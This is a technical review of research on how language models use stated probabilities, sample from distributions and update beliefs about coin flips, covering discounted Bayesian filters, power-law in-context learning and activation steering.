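When the probability of heads doesn't change with the stated rate, the model may be ignoring the rate, or using it only when asked for an estimate and not when completing a report of a flip. A chat model can also work out which outcome is likelier and then give that outcome every time. Asking for both an estimate and a completion at two stated rates distinguishes these three failures. The table shows what to expect from a model that otherwise gives heads a probability of 0.70.

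| Failure | Estimates when told 20% and 80% | Probability of heads when told 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rate | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Uses the rate only in estimates | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Knows the rate but doesn't sample from it | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 and 1 |

The question about the estimate should require some calculation, because a model can repeat "20%" from the prompt without using it. For example, the researcher could ask for the chance of two heads in a row, which is 0.04 if the rate of heads is 20%. Gupta and colleagues measured only completions, so their base models could belong in either of the first two rows.

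### Correct answers and wrong completions

In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers with their completions. A later revision covers ten open-weight models with 14 to 235 billion parameters. Each scenario appears once as a multiple-choice question about a probability and once as an unfinished text. One text describes two coins, each five times more likely to land heads than tails, and stops just before giving the number of heads. The correct probabilities are 0.69 (25/36) for two heads, 0.28 for one and 0.03 for none.

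With fair coins, the models almost always answered the questions correctly, and in most cases their completions favoured the most likely number of heads. When the text also mentioned the result of an earlier set of flips, the completions became much less accurate, but most models still answered the questions well.

Even telling the models that two options were equally likely had limited effect. When a person in the text had to choose at random between A and B, the probability of A ranged from 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.99 for Gemma-3-27B. With heads and tails as the options, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B favoured whichever one the prompt named first. The older chat models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested did not show this pattern, so the wording of a biasing statement may matter more for some models than for others.

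Mondal and colleagues illustrate the gap with a medical example. The prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards, and the share of workers in those wards. Together, these figures imply that Sam, a hospital worker, has a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. When asked for Sam's chance of anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. But when it completed a sentence about the condition Sam was most likely to have, though burnout was more likely, it assigned a probability of 99.08% to "anxiety".

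The two prompts differ slightly, because the question is about the probability of one condition, whereas completing the sentence requires comparing all three. The model chose the wrong condition, but its near certainty isn't a mistake in itself, since only one condition can be the most likely. The example still shows that a correct answer about a probability doesn't guarantee that the model will take that probability into account when completing a sentence.

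### Asking the model to be the coin

A researcher can ask a chat model to act as a coin instead of completing a report about one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two rates, it answered B instead. The model used the instruction, but only to choose the likelier answer. As the stated rate of A fell from 0.70 to 0.30, the share of A answers fell from 1 to 0, a slope of 2.5.

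When asked for the whole distribution in one call, the model gave the correct probabilities, 0.70 and 0.30. Across five target distributions, the distributions it stated had an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.03 from the targets. Prompts that asked for one sample at a time produced TVDs of 0.43 to 0.52, even when they warned the model about its bias or took it through a sampling procedure.

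Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 between the logits of the two answers. For some targets, the difference was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Sampling divides this difference by the temperature, so Jang and colleagues calculate that the temperature would have to be about 17, but the service allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about a thousand to one.

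Step-by-step procedures fail because they need a random number, which the model has to make up. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. If the procedure is to answer A for numbers up to 70 and B otherwise, 42 always leads to A. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

An accurate description is weak evidence of knowledge when the prompt contains the rates, because the model can copy them. A stronger test in the same study used 100 survey questions without the results in the prompt. GPT-4o's descriptions of how Americans had answered had an average TVD of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one call for each. So GPT-4o had some information about the distributions that its individual answers did not reflect.

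Other studies disagree about how well models sample. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) finds that larger models can generate samples that match a stated distribution well, in some cases better than a true random sampler. It treats this as a surprising strength, but a match that close suggests the samples were not independent. In 100 independent flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the number of heads typically misses 70 by three or four. A model that lists 100 results can keep count and adjust later results to bring the total closer to 70. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) likewise finds that models appear skilled at producing many samples at once because earlier outputs influence later ones. It also reports that models asked for people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm produced standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm.

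### How phrasing changes the bias

Xiao and colleagues asked four models for a 0 or a 1 and told them the probability of a 1, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They made 100 separate calls at each of the 101 probabilities and added up the absolute differences between the stated probability and the observed share of ones. A perfect sampler would still score about 3, because the share of ones in 100 calls varies by chance.

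They described each distribution with four prompts. One gave only the probability of 1, one gave only the probability of 0, and two gave both. Llama-3.1-70B scored 25.36 and 24.79 on the prompts that gave one probability, and 12.50 and 16.59 on those that gave both. The best phrasing varied between models. DeepSeek-V3 did best when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and Qwen2.5-72B did best when it gave only the probability of 0.

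The total score can't show what kind of mistake a model makes. A model that ignored the stated rate and gave ones half the time would score about 25.5, and one that always gave the more likely outcome would score about 25, although the two treat the rate in opposite ways. The plots of observed against stated rates, which Xiao and colleagues provide for all four models, are more useful here.

They also tested whether Llama could recognise a distribution. Given 100 results from a Python program, it was good at rejecting biases that didn't fit them. Its own samples often failed the same test and tended to contain too many ones. Longer reasoning before answering helped Llama slightly but did not consistently improve GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen.

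One of Llama's published answers shows why reasoning may not help. Told to give a 1 with probability 0.75, the model proposed flipping a fair coin three times and answering 0 only if all three flips were heads. That procedure would give a 1 with probability 7/8, not 3/4. The model then made up the results of the three flips.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues reduced the bias with an indirect method. Rejection sampling is a standard way of turning samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. In their verbalized version, the model decides which samples to discard:

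1. A computer draws a 0 or a 1 from a fair coin.
2. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the value drawn.
3. The model replies T to accept the value or F to reject it.
4. The computer keeps accepted values and repeats the process until it has enough of them.

Let p be the target probability of 1 and q the probability of 1 under the coin that makes the proposals. The correct acceptance probabilities are

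A(1) = p / (Mq) and A(0) = (1 − p) / (M(1 − q))

where M is the larger of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q). For p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, M is 1.5, so the model should accept every 1 and a third of the zeros. Out of 300 proposals, about 150 are ones, all of which survive, and about 150 are zeros, of which 50 survive. The accepted values are then 75% ones.

The method lowered the error for every model. Lower scores in the table are better.

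| Model | Direct, best phrasing | Direct, worst phrasing | Direct, average | Rejection sampling, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.50 | 25.36 | 19.81 | 6.08 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 16.63 | 30.23 | 21.00 | 11.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.76 | 23.26 | 20.30 | 6.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.72 | 22.64 | 20.27 | 5.47 |

This is surprising at first, because accepting a third of the zeros is itself a biased coin flip, which these models do badly. Xiao and colleagues favour the explanation that the procedure dilutes the model's errors. One of the two values should always be accepted, and the models nearly always did accept it. Errors therefore mainly affect the other value, which makes up half of the proposals.

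Suppose the target is 0.60. The model should accept every 1 and two-thirds of the zeros. If its acceptance rate for zeros is 0.20 too high, the share of ones among the accepted values is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.433) = 0.54, an error of 0.06. In direct sampling, an error of 0.20 would change the share of ones by the full 0.20. The benefit shrinks for more extreme targets. At a target of 0.95, the same error in the acceptance rate gives a share of 0.80, an error of 0.15.

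Xiao and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this argument. When the proposals come from a fair coin, their bound guarantees an improvement at a target of 0.75 if the model's error is below one third. At a target of 0.95, the guarantee holds only if the error is below about 0.05. The comparison assumes that errors are equally large in both tasks.

To see how much the wording of the prompt contributed, they always proposed a 1, so the computer's coin flips no longer added randomness, and chose the target so that the correct acceptance probability ran from 0 to 1. Llama's error was 11.86, better than its 19.81 for direct sampling but much worse than its 6.08 with the full method. GPT-4.1-nano got worse, at 26.68. In its explanations, Llama often left M out of the calculation. Telling it how to include M corrected the arithmetic but raised the full method's error slightly, from 6.08 to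 7.36. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the model calculating the acceptance probability correctly.

The computer's coin flips may account for more of the gain than the proof suggests. In one printed reply, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 with probability 1/3, noted that it had no random number generator, and rejected the 0 because 1/3 is below 1/2. A model that always followed this rule would return only ones for targets above two-thirds, only zeros for targets below one-third, and an even mix in between. It would add no randomness of its own, yet it would score about 14, which is better than all four models' averages for direct sampling. Llama's actual score of 6.08 shows that its decisions also varied in roughly the right way. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 11.00.

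Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals come from outside the model, but argue that the model's decisions are still central to the method. That is reasonable if the aim is to produce better samples. The method is less useful for measuring a prior, because it changes the task without correcting the probabilities the model gives to 0 and 1 when asked for them directly.

### Converting a supplied random number

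Gu, De and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts of the task more completely in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They tested models from the Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families, including models that reason at length before answering. Each prompt asked for a single value from a stated distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probabilities, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a normal distribution. They ran each prompt in 1,024 independent calls.

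None of the models reproduced these distributions. Statistical tests of fit for four Qwen3 and Gemini models all gave p-values close to zero. With 1,024 samples, such tests can detect fairly small biases, so the p-values alone don't show how serious the errors were. In one practical example, the prompt told the model to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of calls and B in 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who knew this could succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random choice.

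The biases depended partly on the order of the options. With the list "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up", but when the list began with "up" and "down", they tended to choose "left" and "right". The biases persisted at temperatures from 0 to 2 and with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

Gu and colleagues then put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a sample based on it, which leaves the model only ordinary calculation. In one example, the target probabilities were 0.2 for left, 0.4 for right, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for down. A model can divide the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so a supplied number of 0.64 gives "up". For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model would answer heads whenever the number is below 0.7.

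Larger models did this well. Qwen3-32B closely matched the target probabilities for the four directions. With ten equally likely digits, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all passed the test of fit with the same p-value, 0.23, as expected if they all converted the same numbers correctly. Only the models with at least 8 billion parameters passed for the normal distribution, which requires a harder calculation. These models could use a stated distribution once they had a random number, so their failures in direct sampling don't show that they misunderstood the distribution.

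However, a correct conversion gives no information about a model's prior. Once the prompt contains both the rate and the random number, the same answer is right whether the model favours heads or tails.

The model also needs a source of random numbers. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a random number generator and a seed, the number the generator starts from, and had them work through the code without running it. Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. Letting Gemini models run code did not reliably give random results, because the models usually didn't set a seed and the software environment seems to have started every run from the same one. Telling them to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. When models that couldn't run code had to choose the seed themselves,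 they favoured particular seeds and the bias returned.

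## Showing the model samples

A researcher can also shift a model's prediction by listing flips of the coin instead of stating its bias. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails", with up to a hundred results, and measured the probability of heads on the next flip. The base models had mostly ignored a stated rate, but they responded to flips. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips helped further, though a gap remained even after a hundred. Results for dice were similar, and the examples improved the base models' dice predictions more than the tuned models'.

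Samanta and colleagues saw the same trend when they showed models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, from coins with a bias of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The predictions for the three coins moved apart as the models saw more flips.

Showing the model coin flips may work better than stating the rate of heads because flips look like the text the model has to continue. Li and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B was given a list of 64 flips, its probability of heads on the next flip rose with the share of heads in the list, with a slope of 0.74. When the prompt stated a rate instead, the slope was only 0.01.

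A large effect from three flips suggests a weak prior. Suppose a model initially gives heads a probability of 0.70, then sees three flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. If its prior has a strength of 5, its average distance from the correct probability falls from 0.50 to 0.31. If the strength is 100, the distance falls only to 0.49.

The gap after a hundred flips is harder to explain with a prior. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would still miss this coin's bias by about 0.03 on average, because of chance in the flips. A prior of strength 5 with a mean of 0.70 would raise this only to about 0.04. A gap larger than that suggests that the model doesn't make full use of the flips, perhaps because it gives too little weight to the older ones.

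### A coin that changes halfway

To see how the models update, Gupta and colleagues gave them sequences of 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with θ = 0.75 and the last 50 from a coin with θ = 0.25. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who assumes a fixed bias would, on average, give heads a probability of 0.74 after the first 50 flips, 0.66 after ten flips of the second coin, and 0.50 at the end. The models' predictions moved towards the second coin's bias faster than this Bayesian's would.

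Gupta and colleagues described this with a discount factor γ, which shrinks both parameters of the Beta distribution before adding the new flip:

After heads: α becomes γα + 1, and β becomes γβ

After tails: α becomes γα, and β becomes γβ + 1

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With γ = 0.88, the latest flip has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.88, and the one before that 0.77. The average prediction after ten flips of the second coin is then 0.39 instead of 0.66.

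The weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so even in a very long prompt, the belief rests on only that many flips' worth of evidence. The table shows each fitted γ and the memory, in flips, calculated from it.

| Model | γ, base | Memory in flips | γ, instruction-tuned | Memory in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | not listed | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
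| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | not listed | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

After a long run of heads, a single tail lowers the predicted probability of heads from nearly 1 to γ. In Llama-3.1-8B the probability would still be 0.88, but in OLMoE it would fall to 0.33, so one tail would outweigh any number of earlier heads. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which fits 0.91 much better than 0.33.

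They also say that tuned models generally have much lower values of γ. This is true of Gemma and Llama, but Mistral's γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

A short memory could explain the gap that remains after a hundred flips. With γ = 0.88, the prediction keeps following chance runs in the most recent flips. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the prediction would be off by about 0.08 on average, and more flips would not reduce the error.

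The rule shrinks the prior along with the old flips. If the prior has a strength of 100, ordinary updating leaves it with 83% of the total weight after 20 flips, while a γ of 0.88 leaves it with about half. A strength estimated from the first flip or two would therefore badly overstate how long the prior lasts in a model that discounts old evidence.

### The order of the flips

The discounted rule has one property of a Bayesian with a fixed coin in mind. Let S be α + β and let m be the current prediction, α/S. The new total is γS + 1 whichever way the coin lands. The new α is γα plus 1 with probability m, so its average is γα + m. The average of the next prediction is

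(γα + m) / (γS + 1) = m(γS + 1) / (γS + 1) = m

The expected prediction doesn't change, which is the martingale property. A model that followed this rule exactly would pass the two-flip check and, on average, the martingale tests of Falck and colleagues.

Exchangeability would fail with three flips. Starting from Beta(1, 1) with γ = 0.5, the first flip is heads with probability 0.50. After heads, the parameters become 1.5 and 0.5, so the second flip is heads with probability 0.75. After a second heads, they become 1.75 and 0.25, so the third flip is tails with probability 0.25/2 = 0.125. The table compares this sequence with the other two that contain two heads and one tail.

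| Sequence | First flip | Second flip | Third flip | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.078 |

Any prior over a fixed θ would make the three sequences equally likely. The discounted rule makes the last one about 1.7 times as likely as the others because it ends in two heads, so no such prior produces the rule's predictions. The better a γ below 1 fits a model's predictions, the stronger the evidence that the model has no prior over a fixed θ.

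The rule can also make the flips that a model generates for itself a misleading guide to its prior. Once the memory is full, each new flip moves the prediction a fixed fraction, 1 − γ, of the way towards the result, so the prediction can settle only at 0 or 1, where the flips stop varying. A histogram of long generated runs would then suggest a prior under which every coin always lands the same way, although the rule started from a uniform prior. Drift in iterated learning can mislead in the same way.

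### A flaw or a sensible belief

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. They say they are describing the models' predictions, not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian. But a γ of 0.5 is a large departure from Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias, so the conclusion holds only if the models allow for coins whose bias changes.

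Someone who thinks a coin may change has good reason to discount old flips. Suppose an observer has seen 38 heads in 50 flips and thinks there was a 1% chance that somebody then swapped the coin for one with a random bias. If the next five flips are all tails, a swap is about as likely as no swap. If the next ten are all tails, it is about 130 times as likely. The observer should then give almost no weight to the first 50 flips, and put the probability of heads at about 0.09. An observer who was sure the coin had not changed would put it at 0.63 after the same 60 flips.

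Neural networks can learn this kind of inference. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences of zeros and ones whose bias changed at hidden points. The networks learned to predict about as well as Bayesian algorithms that are given the distribution of such changes. An LSTM, for example, matched the optimal predictor on 10,000 test sequences of 256 digits. Because the bias changed in their training data, these networks predict better by forgetting earlier digits after a change.

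The coin in the 100-flip test changes partway through, so the test can't distinguish a model that always discards old flips from one that discards them only after detecting a change. Both will yield a γ below 1. A coin that stays the same would separate them, because the second model would keep nearly all of its evidence. Gupta and colleagues report γ only for sequences with a change.

Transformers do not inherently forget earlier samples. Feder and Urbanke trained their small network on coins with fixed, uniformly distributed biases, then tested it on sequences whose bias jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. After 256 flips, the network was losing 0.276 bits per flip compared with a predictor that knew the current bias. The exact Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior was losing 0.280 bits, because it still gave both outcomes a probability of about one half. The network had therefore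 learned to adapt about as slowly as was appropriate for its training data, in which a coin's bias never changed.

A discounted rule with γ = 0.88 would lose only about 0.05 bits at that point. But it would keep losing about that much on a coin that never changes, whereas the uniform-prior Bayesian loses only 0.003 bits after 256 flips when θ = 0.4. Which rule predicts better depends on how often coins change. Coins in ordinary text almost never change, but topics, speakers and lists often do, so a model trained on text may predict flips as if coins changed too.

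Several results suggest that pretrained models don't forget at a constant rate:

- Falck and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's uncertainty about a fair coin narrowed at close to the Bayesian rate as the prompt grew. With a memory of about three flips, it should have stopped narrowing almost at once.
- In the experiments of Chlon and colleagues, reordering 20 flips moved an OpenAI model's predictions more than reordering 200 did. With a constant γ, order should matter at least as much in the longer prompt, because the model would ignore a larger share of it.
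- Li and colleagues measured how much 64 listed flips count against new ones. With γ = 0.88 and 16 new flips, the old ones should count for about 2.4 new flips, but across nine models the figure was 20 to 53.

These comparisons are rough. The prompts differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, and for three of their nine models, Li and colleagues had only stated estimates.

The speed of adaptation can also depend on how often the data has changed before. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of 1,000 random numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. After 300 of the new numbers, an observer who assumes a fixed mean would still expect about 392. The model's expected value reached the new mean much sooner. Its predictions spread out just after the switch, as one would expect from a reasoner unsure about the new data,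 and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues then alternated between the two means for ten stretches of 1,000 numbers each, and the model adapted faster at later switches than at early ones. With a constant γ, it would adapt at the same speed every time. A Bayesian learning how often the source changes would also speed up. They present this as early evidence, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with coins.

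The models may thus be closer to Bayesian reasoners than their values of γ suggest, if the coin they are reasoning about is one whose bias can change. A prior for such a coin must cover how often the bias changes as well as the bias itself, and a researcher who leaves out the rate of change will misread the model's response to long prompts.

### Other measurements of forgetting

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted discount factors to dice and continuous numbers, using base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In one task, a die's most common face changed halfway through 100 rolls, and in the other, the mean of a normal distribution moved from 2 to −2. Every fitted γ was below 1, but both tasks contain a real change, so the results have the same ambiguity as the coin test.

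Their rule is also slightly different. It raises the whole posterior density to the power γ before each update, which for a coin means

After heads: α becomes γ(α − 1) + 2, and β becomes γ(β − 1) + 1

This version flattens the belief towards a uniform distribution, whereas the rule of Gupta and colleagues spreads it out around the same mean. After a long run of heads with γ = 0.5, it gives heads a probability of 0.75, while the other rule gives nearly 1. It also shifts the expected prediction towards one half. From Beta(2, 1), a prediction of 0.67 is followed by one that averages 0.62. Someone who thinks the coin is occasionally replaced by one with a random bias would expect a similar shift. The two studies' values of γ therefore aren't directly comparable, which may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues report stronger discounting in tuned models while Gupta and colleagues found the opposite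 for Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are good at discounted updating, because the mismatch between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest is the distance between the filter and the true distribution. A filter with a short memory is always some distance from that distribution, so the percentage can be low even when the filter describes the model only moderately well.

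*Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) likewise treats a model's memory as decaying exponentially. It compares the decay with human forgetting curves and suggests that forgetting may be a reasonable trade-off between stability and quick adaptation.

The coin and dice studies both examined whether attention, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer draws on each earlier token, causes the forgetting. Gupta and colleagues surrounded flips from one coin with flips from another in the prompt. The total attention on either group had almost no correlation with how extreme the model's estimate was under the Bayesian posterior (0.02 and −0.03). However, they used the posterior with γ = 1, which they had already found to describe the models poorly.

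Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the die, where more attention to past rolls goes with a better match to the discounted filter. Yet they write in the introduction that attention scores are decoupled from the quality of inference. Attention and the match to the filter may both change as the prompt gets longer, which would produce a correlation without a causal link. So it is still unclear whether attention explains the forgetting.

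### A rival law

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a law in which old examples never fade but each new one adds less. It concerns a choice between two alternatives, such as answering in character or answering normally. The law uses the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer that the examples support:

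log-odds = b + cN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds before any examples, and c is the strength of the evidence. The α in the exponent is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α of a Beta prior. If α is 0.5, for example, evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

Under Bayes' rule, the evidence would normally grow in proportion to N, since each example multiplies the odds by the same factor. Bigelow and colleagues instead use a smaller power of N, an empirical correction based on earlier work that found a model's loss on each new example falls as a power law.

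They tested the law on five personas, three with psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic characters and two with nihilistic views. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions about statements the character might make, all answered in character, followed by a new question. With few examples, the models rarely gave the character's answer. As the number of examples grew, the probability of that answer rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off near 1.

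### Activation steering as a change of prior

The law also covers activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it reads a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues computed this vector by subtracting the average activations for out-of-character answers from the average for in-character answers. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log-odds in proportion to its strength, regardless of the number of examples. In the law, this changes only b, so they interpret steering as a change to the prior and examples as evidence.

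This makes it possible to calculate the tipping point, where the two answers are equally likely:

N* = (−b/c)^(1/(1−α))

If b = −4, which corresponds to a starting probability of about 2%, and c = 1 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 16 examples. Steering b up to −3 lowers the tipping point to 9, and steering b down to −5 raises it to 25. A small change in the prior can therefore have a large effect on a prompt already near the tipping point.

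The data don't require this interpretation, though it is a natural one. Since the law adds the two terms, a shift of 1 in the log-odds could equally represent extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues estimate b from the learning curves, so the fit can't independently show which part of the belief existed before the evidence. The law also fails under very strong steering, where the answers return to chance.

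### How good the fit is

The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The law was also accurate for Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98. Its predictions were less accurate for traits that the models already favoured, such as an interest in science (0.87). In a task where the prompt swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

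These figures are impressive for a law with four parameters, but they don't show whether it extrapolates to longer prompts, because the held-out data had different steering strengths rather than more examples. Many of the probabilities are also close to 0 or 1, so any curve that rises at about the right place will correlate strongly with them.

The design can't reveal forgetting either. All the examples in a persona prompt support the same answer, so giving more weight to the old ones or the new ones makes no difference. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the law to averages over 100 random selections of examples, which would hide most effects of order.

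The law has a term for the prior, but it is not equivalent to a prior over a fixed θ. When the examples are mixed, the derivation takes the number supporting one answer minus the number supporting the other and multiplies it by N^(−α). With b = 0, c = 1 and α = 0.5, this gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.071 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.067. These are closer together than under the discounted rule, but any prior over a fixed θ would make them equal.

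*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same law to models that infer the structure of a graph from examples in the prompt. It also assumes that more complex structures start with lower prior odds, and so need more examples to reach their tipping point.

### What the laws predict for long prompts

The two predictions differ most clearly for prompts with many consistent examples. For a choice between two alternatives, Zhang and colleagues' rule multiplies the log-odds by γ before adding the evidence from each new example, so the log-odds approach a ceiling. Under Bigelow and colleagues' law, they keep rising, but ever more slowly. The table compares both with ordinary Bayesian updating, using values chosen so that all three start at 2% and reach 50% at 16 examples.

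| Examples | Ordinary updating | Power law, α = 0.5 | Discounting, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | >0.999 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 256 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.71 |

The near-certain answers in the persona experiments rule out a ceiling as low as 0.71, but stronger evidence per example would raise the ceiling. To tell the laws apart, a researcher would have to measure whether the log-odds are still rising after several hundred examples. This is hard to see on a plot of probabilities, where 0.998 and 0.9998 look the same although their log-odds differ by 2.3.

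With a coin, however, forgetting makes the model more certain after a run of heads than ordinary Bayesian updating would, because it shrinks the prior's count for tails. After N heads in a row, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads odds of N + 1 to 1, so the log-odds grow only as the logarithm of N. Under the rule of Gupta and colleagues, each head multiplies β, the count for tails, by γ, and the log-odds eventually grow in proportion to N. After 20 heads from Beta(1, 1), the rule with γ = 0.88 gives tails a probability of about 0.01, while ordinary updating gives 0.05.

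Prompts in which the coin's bias changes partway through give a sharper test. The power law gives every example the same weight regardless of position, so after 500 flips of a coin that favours heads, it would take about 500 flips with the opposite bias to cancel them. A discounted model with γ = 0.88 would switch after about six flips, however long the first stretch was. A Bayesian model that allows for changes would also switch quickly, but its estimate would be steadier than the discounted model's while the bias stayed the same.

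The evidence so far fits neither law well. Llama-3.2 adapts quickly after 1,000 numbers, which counts against equal weights, and the results on fixed coins count against a constant γ. No study seems to have fitted both laws to the same sequences of flips. A direct comparison would use one coin with a fixed bias and several whose bias first changes after, say, 50, 200 or 500 flips. It would also reorder the flips within each stretch of constant bias.

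## Measuring how firmly a shifted belief is held

An observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.50 after one head in two flips, and also after 32 heads in 64. The two beliefs look the same until more flips arrive. If the next sixteen flips include only four heads, the probability falls to 6/20 = 0.30 in the first case and to 37/82 = 0.45 in the second. Likewise, when a prompt lowers a model's probability of heads from 0.70 to 0.50, the new belief may change substantially after a few flips or hold through hundreds.

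Li and colleagues measure a belief's content and its weight. The content is what the belief currently predicts. The weight, w, is the number of new flips that would count as much as the belief.

### The exchange rate between old and new flips

To measure the weight, they set a belief at several proportions of heads, π, and then add m new flips, of which a proportion κ are heads. They fit a line to the model's new predictions:

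new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a shows how much of the old belief remains, and S shows how strongly the model responds to the new flips. The weight is

w = m × a/S

A Bayesian with a uniform prior shows how this works. The table gives the probability of heads after 64 flips followed by sixteen more.

| First 64 flips | Then 4 heads in 16 | Then 12 heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads | 21/82 = 0.256 | 29/82 = 0.354 |
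| 48 heads | 53/82 = 0.646 | 61/82 = 0.744 |

The old proportion rises by 0.50 down each column and the prediction rises by 0.39, so a = 0.78. The new proportion rises by 0.50 along each row and the prediction rises by 0.098, so S = 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, which equals the number of flips the old belief was based on.

With n old flips and a prior of strength s, a is n/(s + n + m) and S is m/(s + n + m). The denominators cancel, so w equals n whatever the prior. Underreaction also cancels if it is the same for old and new flips. If a model's answers move only half as far as they should in response to both, a and S are both halved and w is still 64.

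The same approach can measure the strength of the prior itself. If the prompt contains only the new flips, S is m/(s + m), which gives s = m(1 − S)/S. Using this formula, Li and colleagues estimated the strength of Llama-3.1-8B's prior at 14 flips when they read the probability of the next flip, and at 887 when they asked the model for an estimate. But sluggishness doesn't cancel here, so a model that barely responds to flips will seem to have a very strong prior. Llama's estimate hardly changed with the share of heads, even when the prompt listed 64 flips, so we probably can't learn much about its beliefs from the figure of 887.

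### What each kind of prompt changes

Each prompt described a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads, then set the belief with one line, which could be a list of flips, a summary of the counts, a rate reported by a source of stated reliability, or an instruction to assume a certain rate. Li and colleagues also set beliefs by activation steering.

Each belief was measured in two ways, as the probability of heads on the next flip and as a stated estimate, usually of the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. A Bayesian's two answers would match. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's two answers followed the proportion in the prompt. A slope of 1 means they followed it fully.

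| What the prompt contained | Slope, next flip | Slope, expected heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| List of 64 flips | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Summary of 64 flips | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| Reported rate | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Instruction | 0.09 | 1.00 |

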